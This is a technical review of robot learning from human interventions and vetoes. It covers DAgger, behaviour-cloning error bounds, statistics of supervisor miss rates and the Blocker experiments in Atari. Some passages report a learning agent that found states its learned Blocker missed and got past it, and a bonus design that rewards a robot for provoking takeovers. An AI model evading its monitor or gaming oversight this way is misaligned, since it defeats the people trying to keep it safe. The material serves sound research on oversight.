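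The methods so far either ignore the stretches where the human doesn't intervene or train the robot to copy what it did during them. A third possibility is to take silence to mean roughly that the robot is doing well enough not to need correction. A driving instructor, for example, keeps her hands off the wheel when the learner is driving well enough, even if the steering angle isn't exactly what she would choose.

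Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, build a method on this reading, Expert Intervention Learning. They express the teacher's feedback as a constraint on the learner's value function, its estimate of how well things will turn out. With a threshold B for "good enough", and Q for the estimated value of an action, the idea is

Q(s, a) ≥ B if the teacher let the action pass

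Q(s, a) < B if the action made her step in

A program can enforce constraints like these by adding a penalty whenever an estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. For an action that the teacher let pass, the penalty could be max(0, B − Q(s, a)). If B is 0.5, an estimate of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.2, while estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 get none. Training therefore doesn't raise an estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 just because the teacher stayed silent. This is the main difference from the kitchen robot, whose running number for an action rose each time the teacher let it pass.

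By taking over, a teacher judges the robot's behaviour as well as demonstrating how to recover. If a car drifts towards the edge of a track and the teacher grabs the wheel, the car can learn both how to steer back and that the edge is a bad place to be. Spencer and colleagues report that their method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples, about one minute of expert control. The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), contrasts the method with those that rely on demonstrations alone and those that burden the expert with labelling every state.

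A program that must learn the best action everywhere has to query the expert everywhere, while a robot that only needs to be good enough can query much less. The drawback, acknowledged in the paper, is that the constraint is too weak to make the learned policy near-optimal, even though it accurately represents what a tolerant teacher has communicated. In the kitchen example, a threshold of 0.5 would rule out ruining the batter but let the robot step away from the oven repeatedly until it had used up the whole reward.

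A sharp threshold is also a simplification, since people don't react at exactly the same point every time. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore model the probability of an intervention, and learn from the moments when the teacher doesn't intervene as well as from those when she does. In their model, she compares what she would like to happen with what she expects the robot to do. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, give a version in terms of values:

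P(intervention) = Φ((V_h − V_r − c) / σ)

V_h is the value the teacher sees in the situation, V_r is the value she expects from the robot, c is the gap between them that she tolerates, and σ is how erratic her reactions are. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts (V_h − V_r − c)/σ into the probability that she intervenes. When the gap is exactly c, she intervenes half the time. When it exceeds c by one σ, she intervenes 84 per cent of the time, and when it falls short of c by two σ, about 2 per cent. Silence therefore makes a large gap unlikely but still possible, and the more reliably she reacts, the less likely it is.

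### What silence proves

A simple calculation shows how much silence is worth. Suppose that a share p of the robot's proposals is seriously wrong, that the teacher misses a share m of these, and that she never interrupts a good proposal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(good | silence) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p × m)

The numerator is the share of all proposals that are good, every one of which passes in silence. The denominator adds the bad ones that slip through. For 1,000 proposals:

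| Share seriously wrong (p) | Miss rate (m) | Good proposals passed | Wrong proposals passed | P(good given silence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 900 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 900 | 30 | 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 500 | 150 | 76.9% |

When a robot is fairly competent, even a teacher who misses three in ten of its bad proposals lets few bad actions into the record. If she misses the same share from a robot that is wrong half the time, nearly a quarter of the actions she lets pass are seriously wrong. Silence is therefore weakest as evidence of a good action early in training, when the robot makes most of its mistakes and the program has the least other data to offset them.

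Silence multiplies the odds that an action is good by 1/m, whatever the value of p. With a miss rate of 0.3, it multiplies them by about 3.3. For the competent robot, this turns odds of 9 to 1 into 30 to 1, but for the beginner it turns even odds into only 3.3 to 1. If the teacher isn't watching at all, m is 1 and silence doesn't change the odds.

The miss rate may change. A teacher may pay less attention once the robot seems to be doing well, as the Plymouth teacher did when she began typing her notes during sessions. The improvement in p then has to make up for a worse m.

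She also broke the other condition in the calculation, because she blocked many proposals that were perfectly good. If a teacher interrupts a share f of the good proposals, the formula becomes

P(good | silence) = (1 − p)(1 − f) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m)

With p at 0.1, m at 0.3 and f at 0.5, the result falls from 96.8 to 93.8 per cent. A stricter teacher's silence is weaker evidence because she stops more good proposals but no more bad ones, so bad ones make up a larger share of those she lets through. Her interventions lose much more of their value as evidence. Of 1,000 proposals, she stops 70 bad ones and 450 good ones, so only about 13 per cent of her interventions respond to a serious mistake. A program that interprets every intervention as "not good enough" would be wrong most of the time.

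None of the loss functions described so far contains p or m. A designer could allow for them by giving less weight to uncorrected actions in the early rounds, if someone had measured the miss rate. "Good" in this calculation only means "not seriously wrong", which is a much weaker standard than optimal.

### The seconds before a takeover

The calculation also treats each proposal as a separate decision that the teacher makes before the robot acts. This suits a robot with a veto window. But someone watching a moving arm has to see a mistake before reacting to it, and the robot carries on in the meantime.

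Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about two seconds on average to intervene, in which time the robot performed some 15 actions. For example, the gripper might tilt a coffee pod, move it towards the machine at the wrong angle and begin to push it against the rim before the operator takes over. The recording shows her silence throughout these movements, so a program that treats silence as approval will learn to repeat the actions that caused the trouble. For these actions, the effective miss rate is close to 1 however attentive the operator is, and the takeover is strong evidence that something in the preceding seconds was wrong.

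HG-DAgger avoids the problem by discarding all the robot's actions, good and bad. Intervention-weighted regression keeps them all. It gives more weight to the operator's recovery, but still copies the faulty approach to the coffee machine that came before it. Sirius gives zero weight to the 15 actions before each takeover and keeps the rest. When Liu and colleagues treated those 15 as ordinary robot actions instead, the policies did worse.

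A fixed window, though, can be too short to remove all the faulty actions or so long that it removes sound ones too. The right length depends on the operator's reaction time, and Liu and colleagues chose their window by observing one operator. There may also be no clear moment when things go wrong. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) analysed takeovers in simulated manipulation tasks and found that people tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while. The action just before a takeover looked about as good as actions at other times.

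Discarding the actions also leaves a gap in the data. The operator's corrections begin where she took over, with the pod already jammed against the rim. They show how to get out of the jam, but not what the robot should have done two seconds earlier. The program has to learn this from demonstrations or other successful attempts.

Wang and Fitzgerald try to learn from these seconds instead of discarding them. Using 876 corrections by 120 people, they train a value function to rank the moments before each takeover by comparing them in pairs. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse in the teacher's eyes until she steps in, so every earlier moment should rank above every later one. Another lets the value rise to a peak before it drops, and the program must estimate when the peak occurred. These value functions forecast corrections well, but comparing the corrected movement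 with the one the robot had planned was more useful for inferring what the person wanted the robot to do. Both comparisons require only that the correction be better than what it replaced, not that it be optimal.

### Corrections in large pretrained policies

Since about 2025, the same questions have come up on a larger scale with vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains one on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then improves it with data from the model's own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called Recap.

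The program first learns a value function from the outcomes of whole attempts. Each step earns a reward of −1, success ends the attempt with no further deduction, and failure brings a large penalty. If the robot succeeds, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps it still needs. The program then uses the value function to calculate the advantage of an action, which is how much better the next few steps went than the value function had predicted. For example, if the robot is 60 steps from finishing and still needs 55 after taking ten, those ten steps brought it only five steps closer, so the advantage is −10 − 55 + 60 = −5.

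The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label attached:

minimise the average of − log π(a | s) − α × log π(a | I, s)

The label I is "positive" if the advantage of the action exceeds a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise, and α sets the weight of the labelled term. The model receives the label as a short piece of text, so it learns what both better and worse actions look like. When the robot is deployed, the program prompts the model for positive actions.

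Amin and colleagues exempt human corrections from this test and label them all positive. With a threshold of zero, the program would label the ten slow steps in the example negative if the robot took them, but positive if a teacher took them while fumbling with a cardboard box. They call this choice "reasonable if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions".

Elsewhere in the paper they are more doubtful. They write that taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle things such as overall speed. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it wouldn't have tried, and they deny that corrections amount to optimal supervision. The training rule therefore relies on a stronger assumption than its designers accept, much as the kitchen robot's rule did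 in its treatment of silence.

They treat silence more carefully. The value function scores the robot's own actions by how the attempt went, so an action gets no credit just because the teacher didn't intervene. In principle, this also handles the robot's actions in the seconds before a takeover. However, the value function learns from attempts that include the teacher's rescues. If she reliably saves a bad situation and the attempt succeeds, the mistake appears only to have added the time the rescue took, even though the attempt might have failed without her.

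In the reported results, adding data from the robot's own practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

These results provide little evidence about whether the corrections were good, because no experiment compares training with and without them. In box assembly, each round combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included interventions, and output doubled after two rounds. In T-shirt folding, the robot learned entirely from its own attempts, and output still rose by 50 per cent. In another experiment, the robot was trained to stop folding shirts with the collar facing down, and it reached 97 per cent success, again without corrections. Some improvements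 clearly don't need corrections, and the method may tolerate quite a few poor ones.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also use interventions to improve pretrained vision-language-action models, on two tasks for two-armed robots, but they assume that corrections are often suboptimal. On top of the task reward, they give a bonus for the teacher's actions, which encourages the robot to try similar actions without treating them as the best available. However, this bonus can easily end up rewarding the robot for needing correction.

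Suppose a careless action leads to a takeover, after which the robot can expect a task reward of 0.5, while a sound action leads to a state worth 0.8. The takeover also brings a bonus of 1, and later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the bonus back to the previous step, so the careless action appears to be worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.35 and the sound one 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The robot would therefore learn to act carelessly so that the teacher takes over.

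To prevent this, Teegavarapu and colleagues train two value functions. One estimates only the task reward, and the program uses it for everything after the current step. The other adds the bonus for the current step and guides the policy. The careless action is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the sound one, and only the teacher's actions keep the bonus. As she intervenes less often, the bonus gradually disappears from the data. Their program still includes a cloning term for her actions, but the designer can lower its weight, and the task reward can outweigh it. They report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

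## When a supervised policy is close to optimal, and what changes when the teacher leaves

However a robot learns from its teacher, its performance comes down to how much reward it collects. The performance difference lemma connects this total to the losses of single actions. Let the shortfall of a policy be the best achievable expected total reward minus the policy's own. According to the lemma, the shortfall is the sum, over the steps the policy takes, of the expected loss of its actions:

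J(π*) − J(π) = Σ E[V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], summed over steps 1 to H

J is the expected total reward, π* an optimal policy, π the policy in question and H the number of steps. V*(s) is the optimal value of state s, so the bracket is the value lost by taking action a in that state. E is the average over the states and actions that occur when the robot follows π.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a version of this by supposing that the robot follows π for some number of steps before a better policy takes over. If the better policy is optimal and takes over at the start, the robot collects the highest possible expected total reward. Delaying the handover by one step lets π choose one more action, which lowers the expected total by exactly the expected loss of that action. After H delays, π makes every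 choice, and the reductions add up to the gap between π's expected total and the optimal one.

The example of the kitchen robot that steps away from the oven thirteen times is easy to check. Each step away has a loss of 0.08, and each step back has a loss of zero because going back is the robot's best action from there. The thirteen losses of 0.08 add up to 1.04, which is the difference between the best total, 1, and the robot's total, −0.04.

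The lemma also holds with the teacher's policy in place of the optimal one, which is how Ross and colleagues use it. Some terms can then be negative, because the robot may do better than the teacher would have. In this version, a shortfall of zero means only that the robot does as well as the teacher.

### A bound for a supervised robot

A short calculation turns the lemma into a bound on the supervised policy. Suppose that a share p of the robot's proposals is seriously wrong and that the teacher misses a share m of these. Missed errors then make up a share p × m of all steps, and each has a loss of at most L. She replaces the other wrong proposals with actions of her own, which have a loss of at most κ. The remaining proposals, a share 1 − p, are not seriously wrong, and she is assumed never to interrupt them. They needn't be optimal either, so let δ be the largest loss she tolerates. Over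 H steps,

shortfall ≤ H × [p·m·L + p(1 − m)κ + (1 − p)δ]

If L, κ and δ are average losses instead of upper limits, the two sides are equal.

In an invented example, a task has 100 steps, and the robot can earn at most one unit of reward per step. One proposal in ten is seriously wrong (p = 0.1). A missed error reduces the total reward by five units (L = 5), a correction earns 0.2 less than the best action, and a tolerated action earns 0.01 less.

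| Teacher | From missed errors | From corrections | From tolerated actions | Shortfall at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 5% of errors | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Misses 30% of errors | 15.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 17.3 |
| No teacher | 50.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 50.9 |

The robot makes equally good proposals in all three rows. With the attentive teacher, its behaviour is near-optimal if the stated margin is six units, but not if it is five. Perfect attention would only reduce the bound to 2.9, because her corrections and the actions she tolerates still contribute to it.

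A teacher who blocks good proposals, as the one in Plymouth did, causes a loss that the formula leaves out. If the attentive teacher in the example also replaces half of the acceptable proposals, and her replacements have the same loss of 0.2, the bound rises from 5.3 to almost 14. She would then lose more reward through unnecessary interventions than through the errors she misses.

### What keeps each term small

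κ is small if the teacher knows a good action and can select it. Recognising a mistake is often easier than knowing what to do instead, so a teacher may have a low miss rate and still make poor corrections. The controls matter too. A teacher who knows exactly where the gripper should go may be unable to steer it there with a smartphone. If her corrections cost as much as the errors they replace, catching errors gains nothing.

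m is small if she sees the relevant part of the state and the proposal in time to react. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, slowed down the video games in their experiments so that a person could keep up. They also point out that speed isn't the only obstacle. In Pong, a player may lose a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing looked wrong. They therefore tested only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the overseer can prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. Where the decisive mistake looks harmless, m can be close to 1 for someone who never takes her eyes off the screen.

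L is small if mistakes are reversible. An action's loss is calculated as if the robot behaves perfectly afterwards, so L measures the damage that even an ideal policy couldn't repair. Later mistakes count separately, at the steps where the robot makes them.

Now suppose that one missed error ends the run. With the attentive teacher, the chance of a missed error at each step is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the robot completes all 100 steps in 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, of its runs. With the teacher who misses 30 per cent of errors, it completes about 5 per cent. A teacher who seems tolerable when each missed error loses five units can therefore be wholly inadequate when a missed error loses all the remaining reward.

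δ depends on what the teacher is willing to let pass. Closer attention doesn't reduce it, because she has seen these actions and accepted them. In a long task, small tolerated losses can outweigh the errors she misses. With δ at 0.05 instead of 0.01, they would contribute 4.5 units, more than the attentive teacher's missed errors and corrections together.

Both m and κ have to be estimated by observing people at work. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded late takeovers and imperfect corrections, which suggests that neither m nor κ is zero.

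### When the teacher leaves

Removing the teacher sets m to 1, which accounts for the jump to 50.9 in the example. But this figure assumes that p stays at 0.1, and there is good reason to expect p to rise.

The lemma averages over the states that the policy reaches, which under supervision are the states that the robot and the teacher reach together. Suppose a robot arm sometimes starts to tilt a coffee pod, and the teacher straightens the pod each time. The robot gets plenty of practice with upright and slightly tilted pods. Without the teacher, the first serious tilt leaves the pod on its side, a position the robot may never have encountered. The robot is then more likely to make another mistake, which may take it to an even less familiar state.

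In the example, doubling p to 0.2 raises the bound to 100.8. That is more than all the reward available in the task, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

A teacher who catches every mistake early makes the supervised behaviour good, but she also keeps the robot out of the states it would have to handle alone. A record of her sessions can therefore support claim (a), that the executed actions are good, while containing little of what the robot needs for claim (c), that its autonomous policy is good. The two policies may still perform similarly. In Plymouth, the autonomous robot acted differently from the supervised one, but the children's play hardly suffered. The supervised record alone can't show whether the autonomous policy will perform as well.

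Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose own actions cause it to make further mistakes. The car's program learns to stop at traffic lights from recordings of a human driver. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the program learns to predict braking from braking. This works well on the recordings. On the road, once the car brakes by mistake, the program keeps predicting more braking, and the car never gets going.

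### Quadratic and linear error

Ross and colleagues calculate how bad this can get for a policy that only imitates demonstrations. They measure costs instead of rewards, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states in her demonstrations. Then

cost of the cloned policy ≤ cost of the teacher + H²ε

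At each of H steps, the policy has a probability of about ε of departing from what the teacher would do. After a departure, it may reach unfamiliar states and incur the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most H. Multiplying the H steps by the probability ε and by the later cost of up to H gives H²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, this comes to 100, the highest cost possible.

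The bound describes the worst case, but in some problems the extra cost does grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. If one slip makes every later prediction wrong until another slip corrects it, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 predictions at an error rate of 1 per cent, compared with one for a program that receives the correct previous item each time.

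In DAgger, the teacher first gives ordinary demonstrations, then supplies the right action for states the robot itself reaches. In each round, the program adds her answers to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection. Designers can let the teacher's actions replace some of the robot's, but her average share of the actions over the rounds has to shrink towards zero. Ross and colleagues report that handing all control to the robot after the first round often works best.

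The corresponding bound is

cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of the teacher + uHε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. It plays the same role as L, but with the teacher's behaviour as the standard. The guarantee for DAgger is that, after enough rounds, at least one of its policies satisfies this bound up to an added constant, with ε as the error of the best policy on all the data collected. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1 per cent and u equal to 5, uHε is 5, compared with 100 for cloning.

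The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε means different things in the two formulas. It is the error in states the teacher visits for cloning, but the error in states the robot visits for DAgger, where the teacher's actions may be harder to predict. The linear bound is valuable because it doesn't get worse when the robot leaves the states the teacher visits, but the robot still has to be able to learn the right actions in the new states.

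DAgger also lacks the protection of a veto during training, because the robot has to carry out its mistakes for the teacher to show what to do next. A designer who wants both safe sessions and a competent autonomous robot has to decide which mistakes the robot may make. One compromise, used in HG-DAgger, is to let the robot drift a little before the teacher takes over.

### Whether the robot can recover

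If u is as large as H, the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one. Its advantage therefore depends on recoverability, meaning how little extra cost a good policy incurs in making up for a wrong action. Spencer and colleagues compare three small artificial environments in which one state has zero cost and every other state has a cost of 1 per step. The environments differ only in how long it takes to return to the zero-cost state. The table gives the order of the worst-case extra cost, with figures for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

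| After a mistake, the teacher could return | Cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| in one step | H²ε (10) | Hε (0.1) |
| in k steps, here 5 | H²ε (10) | kHε (0.5) |
| never | H²ε (10) | H²ε (10) |

In the last row, the teacher's advice comes too late to help. A teacher can demonstrate how to hold a cup, but the demonstration is useless once the cup has hit the floor. A robot may also agree with its teacher at almost every step and still do badly, if its one disagreement leads to a mistake it can't undo. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor measure of performance in environments with a high u.

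Spencer and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks" regime between the easy and hopeless cases, in which the program can't reproduce the teacher perfectly but her demonstrations visit every state at least occasionally. The extra cost of cloning is then at most HCuε, where C is the largest factor by which the robot visits any state more often than she did. With H = 100 steps, an error rate ε of 0.1 per cent, u = 1 and C = 10, the bound is 1 instead of 10.

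They propose to reduce the cost further without going back to the teacher. Their program runs the learned policy in a simulator to find which states it visits, then gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. If the robot visits a state ten times as often as the teacher did, her action there counts ten times as much. This can't help with states she never visited, so the program has little to reweight if she always intervenes early.

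Cloning often does much better than its worst case. Spencer and colleagues trained policies on 25 demonstrations each in seven standard simulated tasks, and nearly all came within the normal variation of the expert's score. On a walking task, the policy's average score was 5,349 and the expert's was 5,496. They conclude that these tasks are too easy to reveal the compounding errors that roboticists encounter, because the program can represent the expert's policy almost exactly.

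### Later results on cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound comes partly from how the policy learns and how theorists measured its errors. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which sums −log π(a | s) over every step of a demonstration. This sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would take the teacher's whole sequence of actions in those states, so minimising it fits complete runs instead of treating each step as an unrelated prediction.

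If the teacher's policy is deterministic and the program can represent it, the probability of departing from it anywhere in a run falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A departure can cost at most R, the range of the total reward. The shortfall relative to the teacher is therefore of the order

R × log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the program can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the robot can earn up to one unit at every step, R equals H and the shortfall grows linearly with the length. Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the teacher for answers during training, as DAgger does, can't improve on this in general without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the cloned policies worse.

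Their result requires the program to use the same policy at every step, since learning a separate policy for each step brings back the quadratic growth. The result also compares the robot only with the teacher, who can be arbitrarily bad.

Foster and colleagues measure the teacher's work in whole demonstrations, but Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the individual states for which she supplies an action, which changes the comparison. They analyse a version of DAgger that asks about one state per round. Its shortfall is of the order μH log|Π| / N after N answers, where μ is the loss from recovering from a mistake, much like u. If an answer on request takes C times as much effort as one step of an ordinary demonstration, asking requires less effort overall when C is well below R/μ. For a task with R = 100 and μ = 5, the break-even value of C is around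 20, ignoring constants. In simulation, their program matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

A teacher who takes over a supervised robot's controls for three seconds provides dozens of consecutive actions, which may take less effort than answering a separate question about each state. This should favour interactive teaching, but Li and Zhang leave it out.

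The assumption that the program can represent the teacher's policy is harder to accept for robots. A person may react to a sound the robot can't hear, and no policy the robot could learn would then reproduce her behaviour. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), Rohatgi and colleagues showed in 2025 that errors multiply again in such cases. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also gives evidence that, when errors grow with the length of a task, this mismatch may be a more basic cause than a shortage of demonstrations.

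Continuous actions cause a separate problem. A program that can learn to press the same button as its teacher still can't learn to turn a steering wheel by exactly the same angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out by themselves. An error that grows by 10 per cent per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

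Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Imitating the teacher closely requires the robot to react to small deviations, but a reaction that steadies one system destabilises the other. The result applies to smooth policies that choose one action from the current state, either deterministically or with the same random noise in every state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time or use more complex randomness can avoid the exponential growth in error, and ordinary cloning can too if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these remedies, committing to several actions at a time and widening the spread of states. If the system is unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method can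 avoid exponential growth in error from demonstrations alone, which is a strong argument for keeping a teacher available during training.

Compounding errors aren't always the main problem. Many robots carry out several actions before they look again, and designers often say this reduces such errors. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation on a simulated furniture task by using HG-DAgger to reduce compounding errors. Reducing the errors changed the best number of actions to commit to, but much less than switching to a demonstrator who reacted only to the current state. People remember what they have just done and seen, and a robot that sees only the last frame or two can't copy decisions based on that memory. When the robot was given a long enough history, committing to several actions no longer helped.

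Most of these bounds also treat the teacher's policy as the standard, mistakes included. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what it takes to learn what she would do without those mistakes. In their model, a share of her actions is noise. With demonstrations alone, the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, partly because clean demonstrations become rare. If 5 per cent of actions are noise, fewer than 1 in 150 demonstrations of 100 steps contain none. If the program can query the teacher about the states it reaches, the number of rounds of queries needed grows only roughly as the square of the task's length.

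This result holds only if the program knows how often and in what way the teacher errs, or if her intended policy is deterministic and her errors are fairly rare and spread out. A teacher who makes the same mistake every time doesn't fit this model well. The experiments involve arithmetic and language models, so they provide no direct evidence about robots.

### Replacing the veto with a learned one

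If problems start when the teacher leaves, one solution is to train a substitute for her. Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate a person's vetoes. Their robots were programs learning to play three Atari games by trial and error. In each game, they counted one outcome as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

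For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The program received a penalty for each blocked action. The Blocker then learned from the record which actions to block, and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers set it to block in uncertain cases, because missing a catastrophe was much worse than blocking a safe action.

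In Pong and Space Invaders, there were no catastrophes, and the programs still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked with other learning programs, including one previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In the bound, this means the Blocker kept m at zero for a wide range of p.

However, the supervised Pong program avoided catastrophes only because the supervision never ended. After it had mastered the game, it still attempted the forbidden move about once every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the program always choose its most probable action. They concluded that the program kept forgetting how bad the move was as long as it went on learning. A comparison program that was penalised but not blocked did no better and kept causing occasional catastrophes.

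Road Runner was harder because a program can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second, which gave it an incentive to find deaths that the Blocker would miss. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the program learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger there, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight.

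The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on the 20,000 frames of training data. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so the mistakes in the human's record had evidently carried over into the original Blocker. The new rate is a fiftieth of the 0.005 seen without oversight, but it still amounts to one death in every 10,000 frames.

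The Blocker's miss rate, m, was low in the states where the person had supervised and high in the corner of the screen, so a single figure would have been misleading. A program that learns from rewards will tend to move towards states where blocked opportunities become available again. A robot that only imitates its teacher has no such incentive, though it can still accidentally reach states that the Blocker doesn't recognise.

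Saunders and colleagues also estimate how much human time their method needs:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. A program that already avoided the forbidden zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. As a robot improves, it therefore makes fewer errors from which a replacement for its teacher could learn.

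### What a run without corrections proves

A natural sign that a robot no longer needs its teacher is that she has stopped correcting it. Several participants in the kitchen experiment used this test, letting the robot bake a whole cake before declaring it ready.

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, use a related sign that learning is complete, which is that the robot can repeatedly perform the task without asking for a demonstration. The robot pauses and asks for one when it is unsure. Its confidence isn't a reliable guide by itself. For instance, if its examples form a ring around a region with no data, many programs are most confident in the middle of that region. Chernova and Veloso therefore also make the robot ask when a state is too far from all its examples, and they let the teacher correct mistakes that the robot makes confidently.

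A run without corrections is better evidence about the autonomous policy than most supervised data, because the robot chooses every action and reaches each state through its own choices. The evidence gets stronger with more steps. Suppose the policy is fixed and the teacher watches 300 independent steps without correcting any. If she noticed errors at a rate of r per step, the probability of no corrections would be (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when r is 0.0099. She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate of noticed errors is below about 1 per cent.

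She doesn't notice every error, though. If she misses a share m of them, the rate she notices is (1 − m) times the true rate. With m at 0.3, the limit on the true rate is 0.0099 / 0.7, or about 1.4 per cent. If she misses nine errors out of ten, the limit is about 10 per cent, and if she isn't looking at all, the run puts no limit on the true rate.

A robot with an error rate of 1.4 per cent per step makes at least one serious error in about three-quarters of its 100-step runs. In the earlier example, with L at 5 and δ at 0.01, the bound without a teacher would be 8.1 units. That is much better than 50.9, but still worse than what the attentive teacher achieved with a much weaker robot. To bring the limit on the true error rate down to 0.1 per cent, the teacher would have to watch about 4,300 steps without seeing a reason to step in.

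The steps also have to be independent, but successive steps in one run seldom are. If a pod starts the run upright, every step that follows may be easy. Three clean runs of 100 steps each can therefore be closer to three independent observations than to 300. If each run counts as one observation, three clean runs show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 63 per cent of runs contain an error the teacher would notice.

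The evidence is even weaker if the teacher waits for a clean stretch. Suppose she notices errors at a constant rate of 1 per cent of the robot's steps. The robot then has about an 80 per cent chance of producing 300 clean steps in a row somewhere in 3,000. If she stops as soon as that happens, she will usually approve the robot even though it hasn't improved. She can avoid this by holding the policy fixed and choosing the length of the test before it starts.

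Even a properly designed test applies only to the states it covers. A robot that bakes flawlessly in one kitchen may fail in another, or in the same kitchen after someone moves the bowl. The test runs should therefore start from the range of situations the robot will face, including awkward ones that its teacher used to prevent. The results also apply only as long as the policy doesn't change after the test. The Road Runner program had a low death rate for millions of frames under its first Blocker, but it was still learning, and it eventually learned to get past the Blocker.

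## How well people supervise robots

The bounds in the previous section depend on how many errors the supervisor misses, how good her corrections are and what she lets pass. Researchers have measured these things less often than one might expect. Testing people is slow and expensive, so most developers of learning methods use simulated teachers, which typically step in when the robot takes a bad action and take a better one.

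Teegavarapu and colleagues compared this assumption with how people actually supervise robots. They asked eight people who had operated robots remotely to supervise a simulated arm on three picking, placing and assembly tasks. The participants watched through two camera views as the arm trained by reinforcement learning, and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and humans controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

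### Scoring a correction

Judging a correction requires its Q*, which nobody knows exactly for tasks like these. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore trained a separate program on each task and used its estimates of Q* as a reference.

The robot earns a reward only when it succeeds, and later rewards count for less, so the value of an action depends on how long success takes afterwards. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, an action that leads to success in n steps is worth about γⁿ. The researchers could turn this round and convert values into steps:

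score = steps to success after the person's action / steps to success after the best action

For example, when γ is 0.99, an action worth 0.818 is 20 steps from success and an action worth 0.740 is 30 steps from success. If the first is the best action available, it scores 1, and the second scores 30/20, or 1.5.

People's corrections scored 3.16 on average, where lower is better. Demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task rather than stepping in to correct the robot, scored 1.91. Corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant. Compared directly with the action the robot would have taken in the same state, the person's action was better in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

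The researchers also scored each whole stretch of human control by how much closer it brought the robot to success. In 83 per cent of stretches, the person made slower progress than the reference program would have. That is understandable, since few people could keep up that pace with a 3D mouse. It is more worrying that 30 per cent of stretches left the robot further from success than when the person took over.

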